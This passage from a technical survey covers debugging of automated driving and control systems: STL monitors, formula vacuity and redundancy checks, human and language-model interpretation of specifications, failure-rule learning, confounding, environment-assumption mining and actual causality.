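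Zhang and colleagues build two monitors from the epoch. The first marks each new moment as relevant to a violation, relevant to a satisfaction, or irrelevant. On the original six samples it would mark only second 4, because until then the car could still have met its deadline. The epoch goes back to second 2, so anyone using the marks to decide where to look in the trace should check the epoch too. The second monitor measures how far the current value is from contributing to a violation. For the same samples it gives −1 at second 4 and 1 at second 5, whereas the classic reading stays at −1. Zhang and colleagues prove that the lowest value the new monitor has given so far always equals the upper end of the classic range, so that bound can still be recovered.

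They compared the monitors on Toyota's model of a fuel controller and on a model of an automatic transmission, with four requirements and ten random input signals for each. In the plotted fuel-control run, the classic monitor detects a violation shortly after time 15 but misses the recovery at about 17 and four further violations. The new monitor's extra detail adds little computing time. A simulation with monitoring takes about a second, of which the quantitative version of the new monitor uses 15 to 81 milliseconds on average, depending on the requirement, and the classic monitor uses 15 to 42. The experiments examined the monitors' output and speed, not whether engineers find faults faster with them.

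"Causation" here means only that the value at a given moment is part of the reason the formula is false. Zhang and colleagues don't rerun the system with anything changed, and the monitors can't be used to find out why the car was going so fast.

Even a correct list of conditions and moments may be too low-level for an engineer. In *Trace Diagnostics for Signal-based Temporal Properties*, Boufaied, Menghi and colleagues (2022) complain that existing diagnostic tools either give explanations that engineers can hardly understand or can't handle complex signal behaviour. Their tool works with requirements written in a language of common patterns. This seems promising because a pattern records some of what the requirement's author intended. If a requirement is written as a trigger and a response with a deadline, the tool can in principle report that the response came one second late. For the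 braking car, this is easier to use than four numbers, and it shows that the car did slow down in the end, which the implicant leaves out.

### A failure that may not be one

When the car missed its deadline at second 4, the gap was back to 11 m because whatever was in front had moved away. Many engineers would say that the car behaved acceptably and that the author of the requirement forgot this case. A more lenient version requires that, within 2 s, either the speed falls below 5 m/s or the gap returns to at least 10 m. The same trace satisfies this version with a robustness of 1.

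No algorithm can decide which version of the requirement is right, because that depends on what the requirement is for. The diagnosis helped by directing attention to seconds 2 to 4, where it is easy to see the gap recovering. A requirement that is too weak is worse than one that is too strict, because it produces no failing runs that would prompt someone to examine it.

Dokhanchi, Hoxha and Fainekos (2016), in *Formal Requirement Elicitation and Debugging for Testing and Verification of Cyber-Physical Systems*, found a good specimen of a weak requirement in an online survey of people with working knowledge of temporal logic. The task was to formalise the requirement that, at some time in the first 30 seconds, the vehicle's speed $v$ goes over 100 and stays above 100 for 20 seconds. One respondent with a background in formal logic wrote

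$$\lozenge_{[0,30]}\bigl((v > 100) \rightarrow \square_{[0,20]}(v > 100)\bigr)$$

Every possible trace satisfies this formula, even a parked car's, though it looks like a fair rendering. If the speed is 100 or less at any moment in the first 30 seconds, the implication is true at that moment because its "if" part is false, and "eventually" needs only one such moment. Otherwise, the speed is above 100 for the whole 30 seconds, so the implication is true at time 0 because the speed stays above 100 for the next 20. A falsification program would never find a violation, however long it ran, and this could look like evidence that the system is safe. Replacing the arrow with "and" fixes the formula.

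### Debugging a formula before any run

Dokhanchi and colleagues' first algorithm looks for such defects in the formula alone. It makes three checks in a fixed order:

1. Validity: can any trace satisfy the formula, and can any trace violate it? If none can satisfy it, the requirements contradict each other. If none can violate it, the formula is a tautology like the one above.
2. Redundancy: does one of several requirements joined by "and" already follow from the rest?
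3. Vacuity: is there a part of the formula that makes no difference to whether a trace satisfies it?

All three reduce to checking satisfiability, meaning whether any trace makes a given formula true, which existing solvers can do. A formula is a tautology if its negation is unsatisfiable. To test whether a requirement $\varphi_i$ is redundant, the algorithm replaces it in the list with its negation and checks whether the result is satisfiable. If not, the other requirements imply $\varphi_i$.

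For vacuity, the algorithm first rewrites the formula so that "not" appears only directly in front of basic conditions. Then it replaces one occurrence of a condition by "false", which can only make the formula harder to satisfy. If every trace that satisfies the original also satisfies this harder version, the condition never mattered. With $\Phi$ for the whole specification and $\varphi_i[l \leftarrow \bot]$ for the requirement with condition $l$ replaced, the solver has to show that

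$$\Phi \wedge \neg\,\varphi_i[l \leftarrow \bot]$$

is unsatisfiable.

The third check finds conflicts that the first one misses. Suppose someone adds a rule to the braking requirement that the speed must always be at least 5 m/s. The two requirements are not contradictory, since a car with an empty road ahead satisfies both. But under this rule the car can't slow to below 5 m/s when the gap shrinks, so it can satisfy both requirements only by always keeping a gap of at least 10 m. The vacuity check detects this by starting from the braking requirement in the form "at every moment, the gap is at least 10 m or the speed soon falls under 5 m/s". It replaces "speed under 5" with "false", which leaves "the gap is always at least 10 m". The two requirements together imply this simpler formula, so the speed part is vacuous. The tool returns the simpler formula, and from it the engineers would see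 that they had unintentionally forbidden any gap under 10 m.

Real-valued signals need preparation first, because a solver for Boolean conditions treats "speed above 100" and "speed above 80" as unrelated and would allow the first to hold without the second. Dokhanchi and colleagues therefore split overlapping conditions into non-overlapping ones, here "above 100" and "above 80 but at most 100", and rewrite the formula with them. In the worst case, the number of new conditions grows exponentially with the number of original ones.

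They tried the algorithm on formulas from an earlier study of VISPEC, a graphical tool that turns a drawing of a requirement into a formula. Twenty participants came from a university and had little or no experience with requirements. Ten came from industry and had worked with requirements, though not necessarily formal ones. Each had ten automotive requirements in English to formalise. Of the 87 formulas checked, 5 failed the validity check, 9 of the remaining 82 had redundant parts, and 5 of the remaining 73 were vacuous. A program could therefore detect a defect in 19 of the 87 formulas without knowing anything about the car or what the participant had meant.

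Redundant formulas often misstate the intended requirement. One task was to specify that, at every point in the first 40 seconds, the speed goes over 100 within the next 10 seconds. One participant wrote this requirement but used "and" to add a second, that the speed stay above 100 for the entire 40 seconds. The second implies the first, so the algorithm reports the first as redundant. However, the second is the one to delete, because the task only required the speed to go over 100 regularly, not to stay there. An engineer who removed the part the tool flagged would keep the mistake.

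Nineteen in 87 is also only a lower bound on the number of wrong formulas. If a participant had written 30 seconds instead of 40, the formula would have had the wrong interval but still been consistent, so it would have passed all three checks.

Most of the checks took seconds, but one formula took 39,645 seconds, or about eleven hours, although it had only four occurrences of basic conditions. For formulas that use only "always" or only "eventually", dropping the time windows and solving the simpler problem is sometimes enough. This was 36 to 333 times faster on eight such cases. Consistency is still hard to check for specifications of realistic size. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025), which proposes another procedure for formulas with bounded time windows, calls checking a set of STL requirements efficiently an important open problem.

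### Runs that pass for the wrong reason

Even a well-written formula can test nothing on a particular run. A car on an empty road satisfies the braking requirement, even with no brakes, because the gap is never under 10 m. Dokhanchi and colleagues call such a trace vacuous, and their second algorithm detects it by checking whether the "if" part of a requirement ever became true.

The test should ignore a condition that comes true outside the period in which the formula uses it. The algorithm finds this period by adding up the start times and the end times of the time windows that enclose the condition. For example, if "always, from second 1 to 2" encloses "always, from second 4 to 6", which encloses "if $c$ then…", the value of $c$ matters only from second 5 to second 8. The algorithm then checks whether $c$ is false throughout that period. This check is fast, unlike the satisfiability checks,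 because it evaluates a simple formula once on a finished trace.

They applied it to runs of the automatic transmission model, which a falsification program had generated while looking for violations.

| "If" part of the requirement | Vacuous runs |
|---|---|
| A shift from second gear to first | 1,989 of 2,000 |
| A shift into first gear | 1,994 of 2,000 |
| Engine speed at most 4,500 for the whole run | 97 of 307 |
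| Vehicle speed of 80 or more in the first 10 s | 1,996 of 2,000 |

Only 11 of the 2,000 runs contained a shift from second gear to first, so only those 11 tested the rule about what must follow that shift. The absence of violations in 2,000 runs is therefore not strong evidence that the system satisfies the rule.

The formula for the fourth requirement seems to have the defect that the paper is about. In English, the requirement is that within 10 seconds the speed is more than 80 *and* from then on the engine speed stays below 4,500. The formula in the paper has "eventually" followed by an implication, like the survey answer above. Any run in which the speed is under 80 at some moment in the first 10 seconds satisfies it, including every run that starts from rest. The algorithm correctly flagged nearly all of the runs. The remedy here is to correct the formula, since generating runs with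 more acceleration would not help.

Vacuous runs can also distort the comparison between failing and successful runs. If the braking car succeeded mostly on an empty road, the clearest difference will be that the failing runs had something in front of the car, which doesn't explain why it failed to brake in time. Removing the vacuous runs first limits the comparison to runs in which the car had to brake.

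The same kind of substitution can help with a failed run. When two conditions joined by "and" are not satisfied together, Dokhanchi and colleagues replace one of them with "true" and evaluate the formula again on the same trace. If the formula now holds, that condition was the source of the violation. This method is less precise than an implicant because it identifies a part of the formula but not a moment in the run. However, any tool that can evaluate a formula can do it.

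### How well people read formulas

These algorithms catch logical defects, but people must judge whether a formula expresses what its author wanted. Papers in the field often assert that people can do this because temporal logic is precise and resembles language. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, looked for evidence and found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed formal specifications were interpretable to humans. None of those papers had anyone other than its authors try to interpret the specifications.

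They then ran an experiment with 62 participants, some from the general public and others from formal-methods research groups. Participants saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and an STL specification for the blue team's movements. To win, the blue team had to avoid immobile red players, reach a flag and bring it home. Participants had to say whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win the game. The possible answers were: yes; no, because some permitted plans lose; and no, because no plan can satisfy the specification. After an introduction to the notation and some practice with feedback, they each answered 30 such questions.

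On average, participants got 45% right, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. That is better than the 33% expected from random guessing among three answers, but worse than the roughly 50% they would have scored by answering "yes" every time, since half of the specifications in the pool were valid. Participants tended to answer "yes" too often, and were wrong more often than right on specifications that permitted a losing plan, which in engineering would mean approving requirements that allow accidents. They were right more often than wrong on valid specifications.

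Familiarity with formal methods helped only modestly (its rank correlation with the score was 0.28), and just 13 participants counted as familiar. Siu and colleagues also presented some formulas as indented English text and others as decision trees. Neither format made a significant difference, nor did the formula's length or nesting. Participants were almost as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, and those who knew formal methods were particularly prone to overconfidence.

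The task was harder than just reading a formula. Participants had to think of every plan the specification allowed and work out how the game would end, so some errors may come from the game rather than the logic. They also had no stake in the system, while an engineer knows the car and can ask a colleague. Still, somebody who reviews a safety requirement also has to imagine behaviours that the formula permits but the author would not want. If anything, there are more such behaviours for a car in traffic than on a small grid with red players who never move.

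Siu and colleagues summarise earlier studies of trained readers, which are consistent with these findings. Computer scientists trained in the specification language Z sometimes reasoned as they would in everyday language, especially when a formula referred to real things. Students on a specification course recognised the symbols of Z in 89% of cases but interpreted logical implications correctly in 79%. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) studied students and researchers who knew LTL, an older temporal logic without time windows or numbers. They misunderstood "eventually" and "until", and sometimes left out an "always" or "eventually" or added one by accident. They made many mistakes translating English into logic but did rather well in the other direction.

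That asymmetry matters for debugging because an engineer may correctly say what a formula means and still fail to notice what it permits. Reading a requirement aloud is therefore a weaker check than it seems. In the survey answer about the speed of 100, for example, the English version, "at some point, if the speed is over 100, it stays there", sounds like a requirement.

### Formulas from language models

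Engineers usually write requirements in natural language first, and researchers now use language models to translate them into STL. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* cautions that this needs accurate human supervision because the models make errors and hallucinate. Two 2026 papers try to improve the translation. *ReasonSTL* gives the model tools and rewards its reasoning steps during training, and it comes with a benchmark, STL-BENCH. *Feedback Makes Perfect* translates in a closed loop, so that feedback on a formula can improve it, and stores each formula as a tree that programs can process.

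A tree guarantees correct grammar, but the tautology from the survey is grammatical too. The tautology also shows why translators are hard to score. It differs from the correct formula by one symbol, so a measure of textual similarity would rate it nearly perfect, even though no run can violate it. "Never under 5 m" and "always at least 5 m", on the other hand, look different but mean the same thing. Handling both cases correctly requires comparing the formulas' meanings, either with a solver or on many traces.

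Part of the difficulty is that English requirements can have two readings that people easily confuse. STL-BENCH separates them with special conditions for a signal that rises or falls past a threshold. "Whenever the gap *is* under 10 m" starts a new deadline at every moment the gap stays under 10 m, while "whenever the gap *falls* under 10 m" starts one deadline, at the crossing. Both versions give the same verdict on the six samples above, because the deadline that the car misses starts at second 2, when the gap crosses the threshold. If the car instead follows a lorry at 8 m for a minute and slows to 4 m/s only once, at the beginning, it satisfies the second version and violates the first.

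Supervising a language model's translations is close to the task that Siu and colleagues' participants did badly. Dokhanchi and colleagues' three checks work on a formula from any source, so they can remove some bad translations before a person sees them. For the rest, it may be better to show the engineer runs instead of formulas. When a model produces two translations, a solver can look for a trace that satisfies one and violates the other, such as the minute behind the lorry. The engineer then only has to decide whether the car in that trace did anything wrong.

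## Which environment conditions go together with failure?

When there are many more parameters than TaxiNet's six, a program can search the table of runs for a rule such as "at dusk, with another car within 15 m". Such a rule shows where failures are common, but its conditions may not cause them.

### Learning a rule from a table

Suppose the braking car completes 1,000 runs, and the engineers record only the hour and the weather for each. The car fails in 80 of them:

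| | Dusk | Day | All hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 30 of 150 (20%) | 2 of 50 (4%) | 32 of 200 (16%) |
| Dry | 20 of 100 (20%) | 28 of 700 (4%) | 48 of 800 (6%) |

A decision tree is a series of questions about the features that sorts runs into groups with similar results. To choose the first question, the learning program tries every feature (for a number such as distance, every useful threshold) and measures how mixed the resulting groups are. A common measure is the Gini impurity. For a group in which a share $p$ of the runs failed, it is

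$$G = 2p(1-p)$$

The impurity $G$ is the probability that two runs drawn at random from the group, with replacement, have different results. For all 1,000 runs, $p$ is 0.08 and $G$ is 0.147. Splitting by hour gives two groups whose average impurity, weighted by size, is 0.138. Splitting by weather gives 0.144. The hour reduces the impurity three times as much, so the program splits by hour first. It then repeats the procedure within each group. In this example it stops there, because rainy and dry runs fail equally often within each group. The rule is the path from the first split to a final group, or leaf.

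An ordinary decision tree labels each leaf with its most common result. Even at dusk, 200 of the 250 runs passed, so this tree would predict "pass" for every run. It would be right 92% of the time but wouldn't show which conditions go together with failure. The usual remedy is to give failures more weight. If each failure counts 11.5 times, failures and passes weigh the same overall, and the dusk leaf becomes "fail". The resulting rule predicts failure for every run at dusk. Only 20% of those runs fail (the rule's precision), but they include 50 of the 80 failures, or 62.5% (its recall). The rule is less accurate (77%) than always predicting "pass", even though it identifies a condition linked to failure, so accuracy is a poor way to choose between failure rules when failures are rare.

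### Rules for a car detector

Kim, Pasareanu and colleagues (2019) learned such rules for SqueezeDet, a network that finds cars in images, in *A Programmatic and Semantic Approach to Explaining and Debugging Neural Network Based Object Detectors*. They tested the network alone, without a controller or a moving car, so a failure here is a badly analysed image. They wrote four Scenic programs, each describing a difficult traffic scene, and used Grand Theft Auto V to render 950 images from each for learning rules and another 950 for testing them. The table recorded the weather, the time, and the model, colour, heading and position of each car. Kim and colleagues added features calculated from these, such as the distance to another car.

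To label an image, they counted the cars the network found ($TP$), the boxes it drew in the wrong place or twice ($FP$) and the cars it missed ($FN$), and calculated

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

An image counted as correct if this score exceeded 0.8. If the network finds the only car in a scene but also draws one false box, the score is 0.67 and the image counts as a failure. An image with four cars counts as correct even when the network misses one of them, because the score is 0.86. A rule learned from these labels therefore can't explain why the network misses one car in a group of four, even if that car is about to cause a crash.

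Kim and colleagues extracted rules with decision trees and with a method called anchors. A decision tree divides the whole table, while the anchors method starts from one image and searches for a short condition under which nearly all similar scenes get the same label. This search requires many trial scenes, so the researchers trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees that vote) to predict the label from the features, and used its predictions instead of rendering every scene. They also ran a variant of each method that used activity inside the network to subdivide the labels. These variants generally improved the rules for success but worsened most of the rules for failure.

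In the first scene, another car intrudes over a striped traffic island. The best failure rule requires this car to be within 8.84 m, to be of the model "Pranger" and to have an x coordinate of at most −200.76. The researchers pasted each rule into the original Scenic program as extra constraints. The distance, for example, takes one line:

```
require (distance from ego.position to otherCar) <= 8.84
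```

The refined program generates only scenes that satisfy the rule. If the rule describes a real weakness, the network should fail far more often on these scenes than it did before. Kim and colleagues generated 500 new images for each failure rule and tested the success rules on the images they had set aside.

| Scene | Failures: original → failure rule | Successes: original → success rule |
|---|---|---|
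| Car on a traffic island | 34.7% → 87.2% | 65.3% → 89.4% |
| One car hiding another at a junction | 27.7% → 44.9% | 72.3% → 82.3% |
| Three cars merging, with the sun ahead | 38.3% → 83.4% | 61.7% → 79.4% |
| One car cutting in, another over the centre line | 10.4% → 57.3% | 89.6% → 96.2% |

Each figure after an arrow is the best result from four methods, which makes the approach look a little better than it is. Of the 16 failure rules, two did slightly worse than the original program. But with 500 images, the sampling error is only about two percentage points, so chance can't explain a rise from 35% to 87%.

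Some of the rules are also very narrow, which is a more serious limitation. The failure rule for the last scene fixes the models of three cars and limits three colour values to set ranges. If the program drew each model uniformly from the 14 available, only one scene in 2,744 would have that combination, even before considering the colours. Kim and colleagues report very low recall for the failure rules on the test images, in some cases zero. They also report that this rule covers 87% of the feature space, which is hard to reconcile with the rule itself. A rule this narrow reliably produces more failures of one kind, which is useful for retraining, but it leaves most of the original failures unexplained.

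A condition in a failure rule doesn't necessarily separate failures from successes. At the junction, the failure rule applies when the time is after 7:30, the weather is anything but "neutral", and the nearer car is less than 11.3 m away. The success rule for the same scene has the same time and weather conditions but requires a distance of at least 11.3 m and one of eight car models. Both rules are paths through a tree that share their first conditions, so only the later ones, not time or weather, separate failure from success. Printing the two rules side by side makes this easier to see.

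New scenes may also fail for a different reason from the old ones. *Bug2Scenario* (2026), a method for generating variations of a failed driving test, separates new failures whose trace matches the original cause from other failures. A plain failure rate, such as the 87.2% above, counts both kinds.

### Rain that has no effect

A rule can also hold in newly generated scenes and still be wrong about the cause. In the table for the braking car, 16% of rainy runs fail but only 6% of dry ones, even though rain makes no difference at either time of day. The totals differ because the car fails more often at dusk, when three quarters of the rainy runs took place but only one eighth of the dry runs. Statisticians call time of day a confounder here because it is related to both the suspected cause, rain, and the outcome.

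Adding "require rain" to the program that generated the table wouldn't expose the mistake. If the program still places most rainy scenes at dusk, about 16% of the new runs will fail, and the rule will seem confirmed. Kim and colleagues used only uniform distributions, which removes the most obvious source of such correlations between conditions, but constraints can still create others. For instance, requiring a car to be fully visible makes its possible positions depend on its size.

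If the table includes the confounder, the engineer can correct for it by comparing rainy and dry runs at the same hour and then averaging over the hours in their overall proportions, 25% dusk and 75% day:

$$0.25 \times 20\% + 0.75 \times 4\% = 8\%$$

The result is 8% for rain and 8% for dry weather, so the estimated effect of rain is zero.

A controlled rerun tests more directly whether rain causes the failures. Repeating the 200 rainy runs without rain, and with everything else unchanged, including the hour, still produces 32 failures, 30 at dusk and 2 in daytime. If rain had caused the difference between the 16% and 6% failure rates, only about 12 runs would have failed. Restoring the rain and moving the 150 dusk runs to daytime reduces the failures to about 8 of 200, the ordinary daytime rate. The comparison should also cover which runs fail, because rain might cause some crashes and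 prevent an equal number, leaving the total unchanged.

A single rerun proves little when the simulator isn't repeatable, but a set of reruns still works. Foster, Hierons and colleagues (2025), in *Using Causal Inference to Test Systems with Hidden and Interacting Variables*, report that pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA move at random even with the same random seed. With 200 reruns, chance would typically move the count of 32 by about five, nowhere near 12. The driving scenarios in their study took about 13 minutes each on average, so 200 would take about 43 hours on one machine.

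Foster and colleagues therefore estimate effects from existing runs. The tester first draws a graph with an arrow from each variable to those it may directly affect. In the example, an arrow would lead from the hour to failure, and another from the hour to rain if the program makes rain more likely at dusk. A standard algorithm uses the graph to choose which variables to hold fixed, here the hour, and a regression then estimates the effect of rain. The estimate depends on the graph, so if the tester leaves out the hour, rain will again appear to cause failures.

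Two conditions may also do harm only in combination, as when wet asphalt reflects headlights at dusk but causes no trouble at noon. Foster and colleagues handle this with an extra term in the regression,

$$Y = aX + bZ + cXZ + d$$

where $c$ measures how much $Z$ changes the effect of $X$. A decision tree can express the same thing by asking about rain only after it has asked about dusk. This sort of causal analysis is still uncommon in testing. *Applications of Causality in Software Testing* (2026), a review of software testing in general, covers 27 primary studies.

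### Tables filled by an optimiser

Rain and dusk would rarely be linked so strongly if a program had drawn them independently at random, but a falsification search can create the link. Suppose only dusk matters, but the first bad failure happens to occur on a rainy evening. The optimiser then tries more scenes like it, and the table soon contains many rainy evenings and few rainy afternoons. Rain looks dangerous because the search sampled it mostly at dusk.

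Some quantities survive this bias. If the optimiser chooses runs only by the recorded features, about 20% of dusk runs fail however many it selects. The totals don't survive. If it spends 75% of 1,000 runs at dusk, about 160 will fail instead of 80. When the sampler's own probabilities are known, the engineer can correct the totals by weighting each run by

$$w = \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

where $p$ is the probability of scene $x$ under the intended distribution and $q$ is the probability with which the sampler chose it. Here each dusk run gets a weight of 1/3 and each daytime run a weight of 3, and the 150 dusk failures and 10 daytime failures again add up to 80. But ten daytime failures now represent thirty, so chance matters more. No weighting can help with conditions that the optimiser never tried.

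The bias is worse when a run's inclusion in the table depends on its result. *Towards Counterfactual Explanation and Assertion Inference for CPS Debugging* (Ghazal, Yusuf and Gaaloul, 2026) builds its training table from repeated searches for low robustness, keeping only the worst run from each search. Each passing row is therefore the run that came closest to failing in a search that found no failure, and the table has no runs that passed comfortably to compare with the failures. Ghazal and colleagues acknowledge that the model they learn from this table captures correlations. They use it only to suggest changes to a failing run, and they rerun the simulation with each change.

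Optimisers also tend to find the same failure many times, which gives it too much influence on any rule learned from the results. *Dynasto* (2026), a method for testing automated driving, filters out near-duplicates after the search. It then groups the remaining failures by the events in their traces, such as a car cutting in or braking, which it detects with STL rules. Learning one rule per group seems sensible, because a single rule for all failures would have to fit crashes that may have nothing in common.

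Plain random sampling avoids these problems but can take a very large number of simulations. *Robust Planning for Autonomous Vehicles with Diffusion-Based Failure Samplers*, a 2025 paper on planning at intersections, reports roughly 5,000 failures from about 800 million simulations run over three weeks, or one failure in 160,000 runs. That simulator was simple. At the same failure rate, a simulator that takes 13 minutes per run would need about four years to produce one failure.

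A compromise is to spread the samples widely but skip some of the simulations. In *Test Generation Strategies for Building Failure Models and Explaining Spurious Failures*, Jodat, Chandar and colleagues (2023) train fast models to predict how clearly an input will pass or fail, and simulate the input only if a typical prediction error could reverse the verdict. Rules learned from the resulting data had an average accuracy of 83%, with 72% precision and 88% recall. These results were significantly better than those of two methods that concentrated their samples near the boundary between passing and failing. When the goal is a rule rather than a single counterexample, it probably helps to take some samples where the system seems to work.

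### Rules about signals over time

The time of day and the weather can stay constant throughout a run, but a driver's use of the throttle and the speed of the car ahead change too much to be described by one value. Giving a decision tree a separate column for the signal's value at each moment doesn't work well. Mohammadinejad, Deshmukh and Puranic (2020), in *Mining Environment Assumptions for Cyber-Physical System Models*, tried this on pairs of signals in which $y$ repeats $x$ after a delay. The delay was under 20 time units in one class and over 30 in the other. The tree grew to 179 nodes and was right half the time, no better than guessing. Yet one short formula separates the classes: whenever $x$ is at least 0.1, $y$ is at least 0.1 within the next 20 time units.

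Learning such a formula from traces means finding one that the traces of one class satisfy and those of the other violate. Mohammadinejad and colleagues start with templates that leave the numbers blank, such as "from time $\tau_1$ to $\tau_2$, $x$ stays below $c$". Their program goes through the templates from shortest to longest. For each, it tries four to ten combinations of values in the blanks and computes the robustness of every trace under each combination. A decision tree then learns from a table whose columns are these robustness values.

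Each test in the tree compares a robustness value with a threshold, so it can be translated back into STL. For example, if the robustness of "$x$ stays below 40" is more than 2, then $x$ stays below 38. Every path through the tree therefore becomes an STL formula. The program stops at the first template that classifies the traces accurately enough.

Starting with short templates keeps the resulting formula readable. On simulated ship tracks, the formula for normal behaviour had two conditions and misclassified 1% of the test traces. An earlier tool's formula misclassified 0.7%, but it had five nested conditions, which few engineers would accept for so small a gain.

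Later work makes the same trade-off explicit. *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty* (2026) asks for the smallest formula that misclassifies less than a chosen share of the traces, which also allows for some wrong labels. Robustness can also guide the learning directly. In *From High-Level Communication Requirements to KPIs via Conformal Signal Temporal Logic Learning* (2026), each trace has a label $Y$ of 1 or −1, and the product

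$$Y\rho(X,\phi,0)$$

is positive when the formula $\phi$ classifies the trace $X$ correctly. A learning program can adjust the formula to make these products larger, which tells it more than a count of right and wrong answers would.

Finding the formula is still computationally hard, even in simpler logics. *LTLf Learning Meets Boolean Set Cover* (2025) notes that Scarlet, an earlier tool for formulas without real-valued signals, can't reliably learn formulas of size greater than 15. When several formulas fit the traces, another approach is to get more information from a person. In *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026), a person labels traces and answers questions in plain language, and the learner found the intended formula in every benchmark with few queries. For debugging, a monitor could label the traces, so the engineer would only need to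 answer the questions.

### Assumptions under which a requirement holds

Instead of asking when a system fails, an engineer can ask what its environment must be like for it to work. An environment assumption $\varphi_{in}$ is a condition on the inputs $u$ of a model $M$ that guarantees the requirement $\varphi_{out}$ on its outputs:

$$\forall u:\; u \models \varphi_{in} \;\Rightarrow\; M(u) \models \varphi_{out}$$

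Mohammadinejad and colleagues required a model of an automatic transmission to keep the engine at or below 4,500 revolutions per minute and the vehicle at or below 120 mph. From 300 throttle signals, their program learned a formula predicting that the model meets both limits if the throttle stays below about 40.4 between times 240 and 480. The formula was right for 98% of another 300 signals.

An assumption that is right for 98% of signals can still allow violations, so the full algorithm includes a falsifier, which searches for an input that satisfies the learned assumption but violates the requirement. If it finds one, the algorithm adds it to the bad examples and learns again. This only corrects assumptions that permit too much. Mohammadinejad and colleagues built a small model that misbehaves if a second input turns negative within 3 seconds of the first. The program learned that the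 second input must stay non-negative for 5 seconds, with 100% accuracy in training and testing. They suggest that the training signals may have included no cases between 3 and 5 seconds. The falsifier can't detect this error, because an assumption that is too strict excludes harmless inputs but allows no violations.

In *Combining Genetic Programming and Model Checking to Generate Environment Assumptions*, Gaaloul, Menghi and colleagues (2021) use a model checker, a program that tries to prove that the requirement holds for every input the assumption permits. An assumption that passes is sound. A sound assumption can still permit almost no inputs, so they also want it to be informative, meaning it permits as many inputs as possible.

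Decision trees are bad at finding informative assumptions because each question in a tree compares one signal with one number. Suppose a component works whenever two inputs between 0 and 10 add up to less than 10. A tree might require both to be under 5, which is sound but excludes half of the inputs that work, such as 8 and 1. Gaaloul and colleagues instead use genetic programming, which repeatedly recombines and alters candidate formulas and can produce sums and products of signals. It found a sound assumption in 31 of 32 cases, compared with 26 for decision trees and 22 for random search. Its assumptions were 20% more informative than those from decision trees and 8% more informative than those from random search.

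More informative formulas are harder to prove. When the researchers tested the component that controls a real satellite's orientation by itself, it violated a requirement on the torque it commands. The test had included inputs outside the conditions the component's algorithm relied on, and the algorithm itself had no fault. The researchers and the engineers worked out an assumption that combines several signals in ten terms. The model checker could neither prove nor refute the requirement under that assumption, but it did prove the requirement under a simpler and stricter one. This trade-off will be worse for a camera network. The checker couldn't load the satellite's full control model, so for most learning-enabled systems the realistic option is a falsifier, which leaves the assumption unproven.

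A mined assumption can show that a failure came from an unfair test. Jodat and colleagues examined an autopilot that should bring an aircraft to a given altitude within 500 seconds. Their program found that the autopilot fails if, for the first 300 seconds, the pilot keeps the nose pointing well down and the throttle almost closed. The aircraft's handbook confirmed that climbing requires a raised nose and enough throttle, so these failures revealed no fault in the autopilot.

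The same reasoning can excuse a real fault. If a car brakes correctly except at dusk, "it isn't dusk" may be a sound assumption, but people drive home from work at dusk, so the car has to brake then too.

### Causes that nobody recorded

If the engineers of the braking car hadn't recorded the hour, the tree would have split on rain, the only remaining feature that reduces the impurity. The rule would have held up on new runs from the same program. The controlled rerun would still have shown that rain wasn't the cause, because it keeps the hour the same whether or not anyone recorded it. But it wouldn't have revealed that dusk was the cause, just as a column for time or cloud couldn't have revealed the shadow in TaxiNet's pictures.

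Among the scenes with many failures, the failure rules worked least well in the junction scene, and Kim and colleagues suspect that a missing feature is the reason. The game sometimes placed pedestrians close to the camera, although the Scenic program contained none, and the network often mistook them for cars. The game had no way to remove the pedestrians or record their presence, so the rules could not include them.

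A leaf that contains both failures and passes means that either the simulator is random or an important feature is missing from the table. At dusk, 50 runs failed and 200 passed, and the table shows no difference between them except the weather, which is irrelevant. Rerunning one of the failures unchanged, several times if necessary, shows which explanation is right. If the result varies, the simulator is random. Otherwise, something that the table doesn't record separates the failures from the passes, and the next step is to compare their images and traces.

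Engineers can sometimes estimate an effect even when a relevant variable is missing from the logs. Suppose pedestrians take up places where the simulator would otherwise put cars, and also cause traffic violations, but nobody logs them. Comparing runs with many cars to runs with few would then be misleading. Foster and colleagues instead use what statisticians call an instrument, which here could be the number of cars the sampler requested. If requesting ten more cars leads to eight more cars on the road and 0.4 more violations per run, each additional car causes 0.4 / 8 = 0.05 violations. This calculation requires that the request affect violations only through the cars that appear, that no unlogged variable influence the request, and that the relationships be linear. A random sampler satisfies the second condition. Foster and colleagues report reliable results from this and their other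 methods on three requirements for CARLA, though they note that instruments tend to give less precise estimates. The method also gives no information about the pedestrians, so an engineer who suspects them still has to find a way to log them.

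## Which objects or inputs caused this particular failure?

To find what caused a single crash, an engineer can rerun the scene without a suspected object, such as the billboard behind the van. One rerun may not identify the cause, because a crash often requires several objects together, and one object can often have the same effect as another.

### When removing one object isn't enough

Suppose the car passes two obstacles, A and B, and then hits a third, C. The engineers simulate the scene again with every subset of the three obstacles. The car hits C when C is present with A, B or both. With any other subset, it hits nothing. This could happen if A and B are both on the left and either one makes the car swerve right, into C.

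Under the simplest test for causation, the "but-for" test, an object or input caused the crash if the crash would not have happened without it. C passes, because without C there is nothing to hit. Taken literally, the test rules out both A and B as causes, because either one alone would still have made the car swerve, even though the car would have driven straight past C if both had been absent.

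Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, developed a definition of actual causality that copes with this kind of redundancy. It describes an event with variables and with structural equations, which state how each variable depends on the others. Let A, B and C be 1 if the obstacle is on the track and 0 if it isn't, and let O be 1 if the car hits C. The reruns then amount to one equation:

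$$O = C \wedge (A \vee B)$$

An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding whatever would normally determine it, and the equations give the resulting outcome. For instance, removing A sets A to 0 and leaves O at 1.

The definition lets us test a suspected cause under a contingency, meaning after making some other changes. Under the version restated in *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004), A is a cause here because removing A averts the crash once B is gone. To keep everything from counting as a cause, the definition requires, among other things, that the contingency not change the outcome while the suspected cause stays in place. Removing B meets this condition because the car still hits C while A is there.

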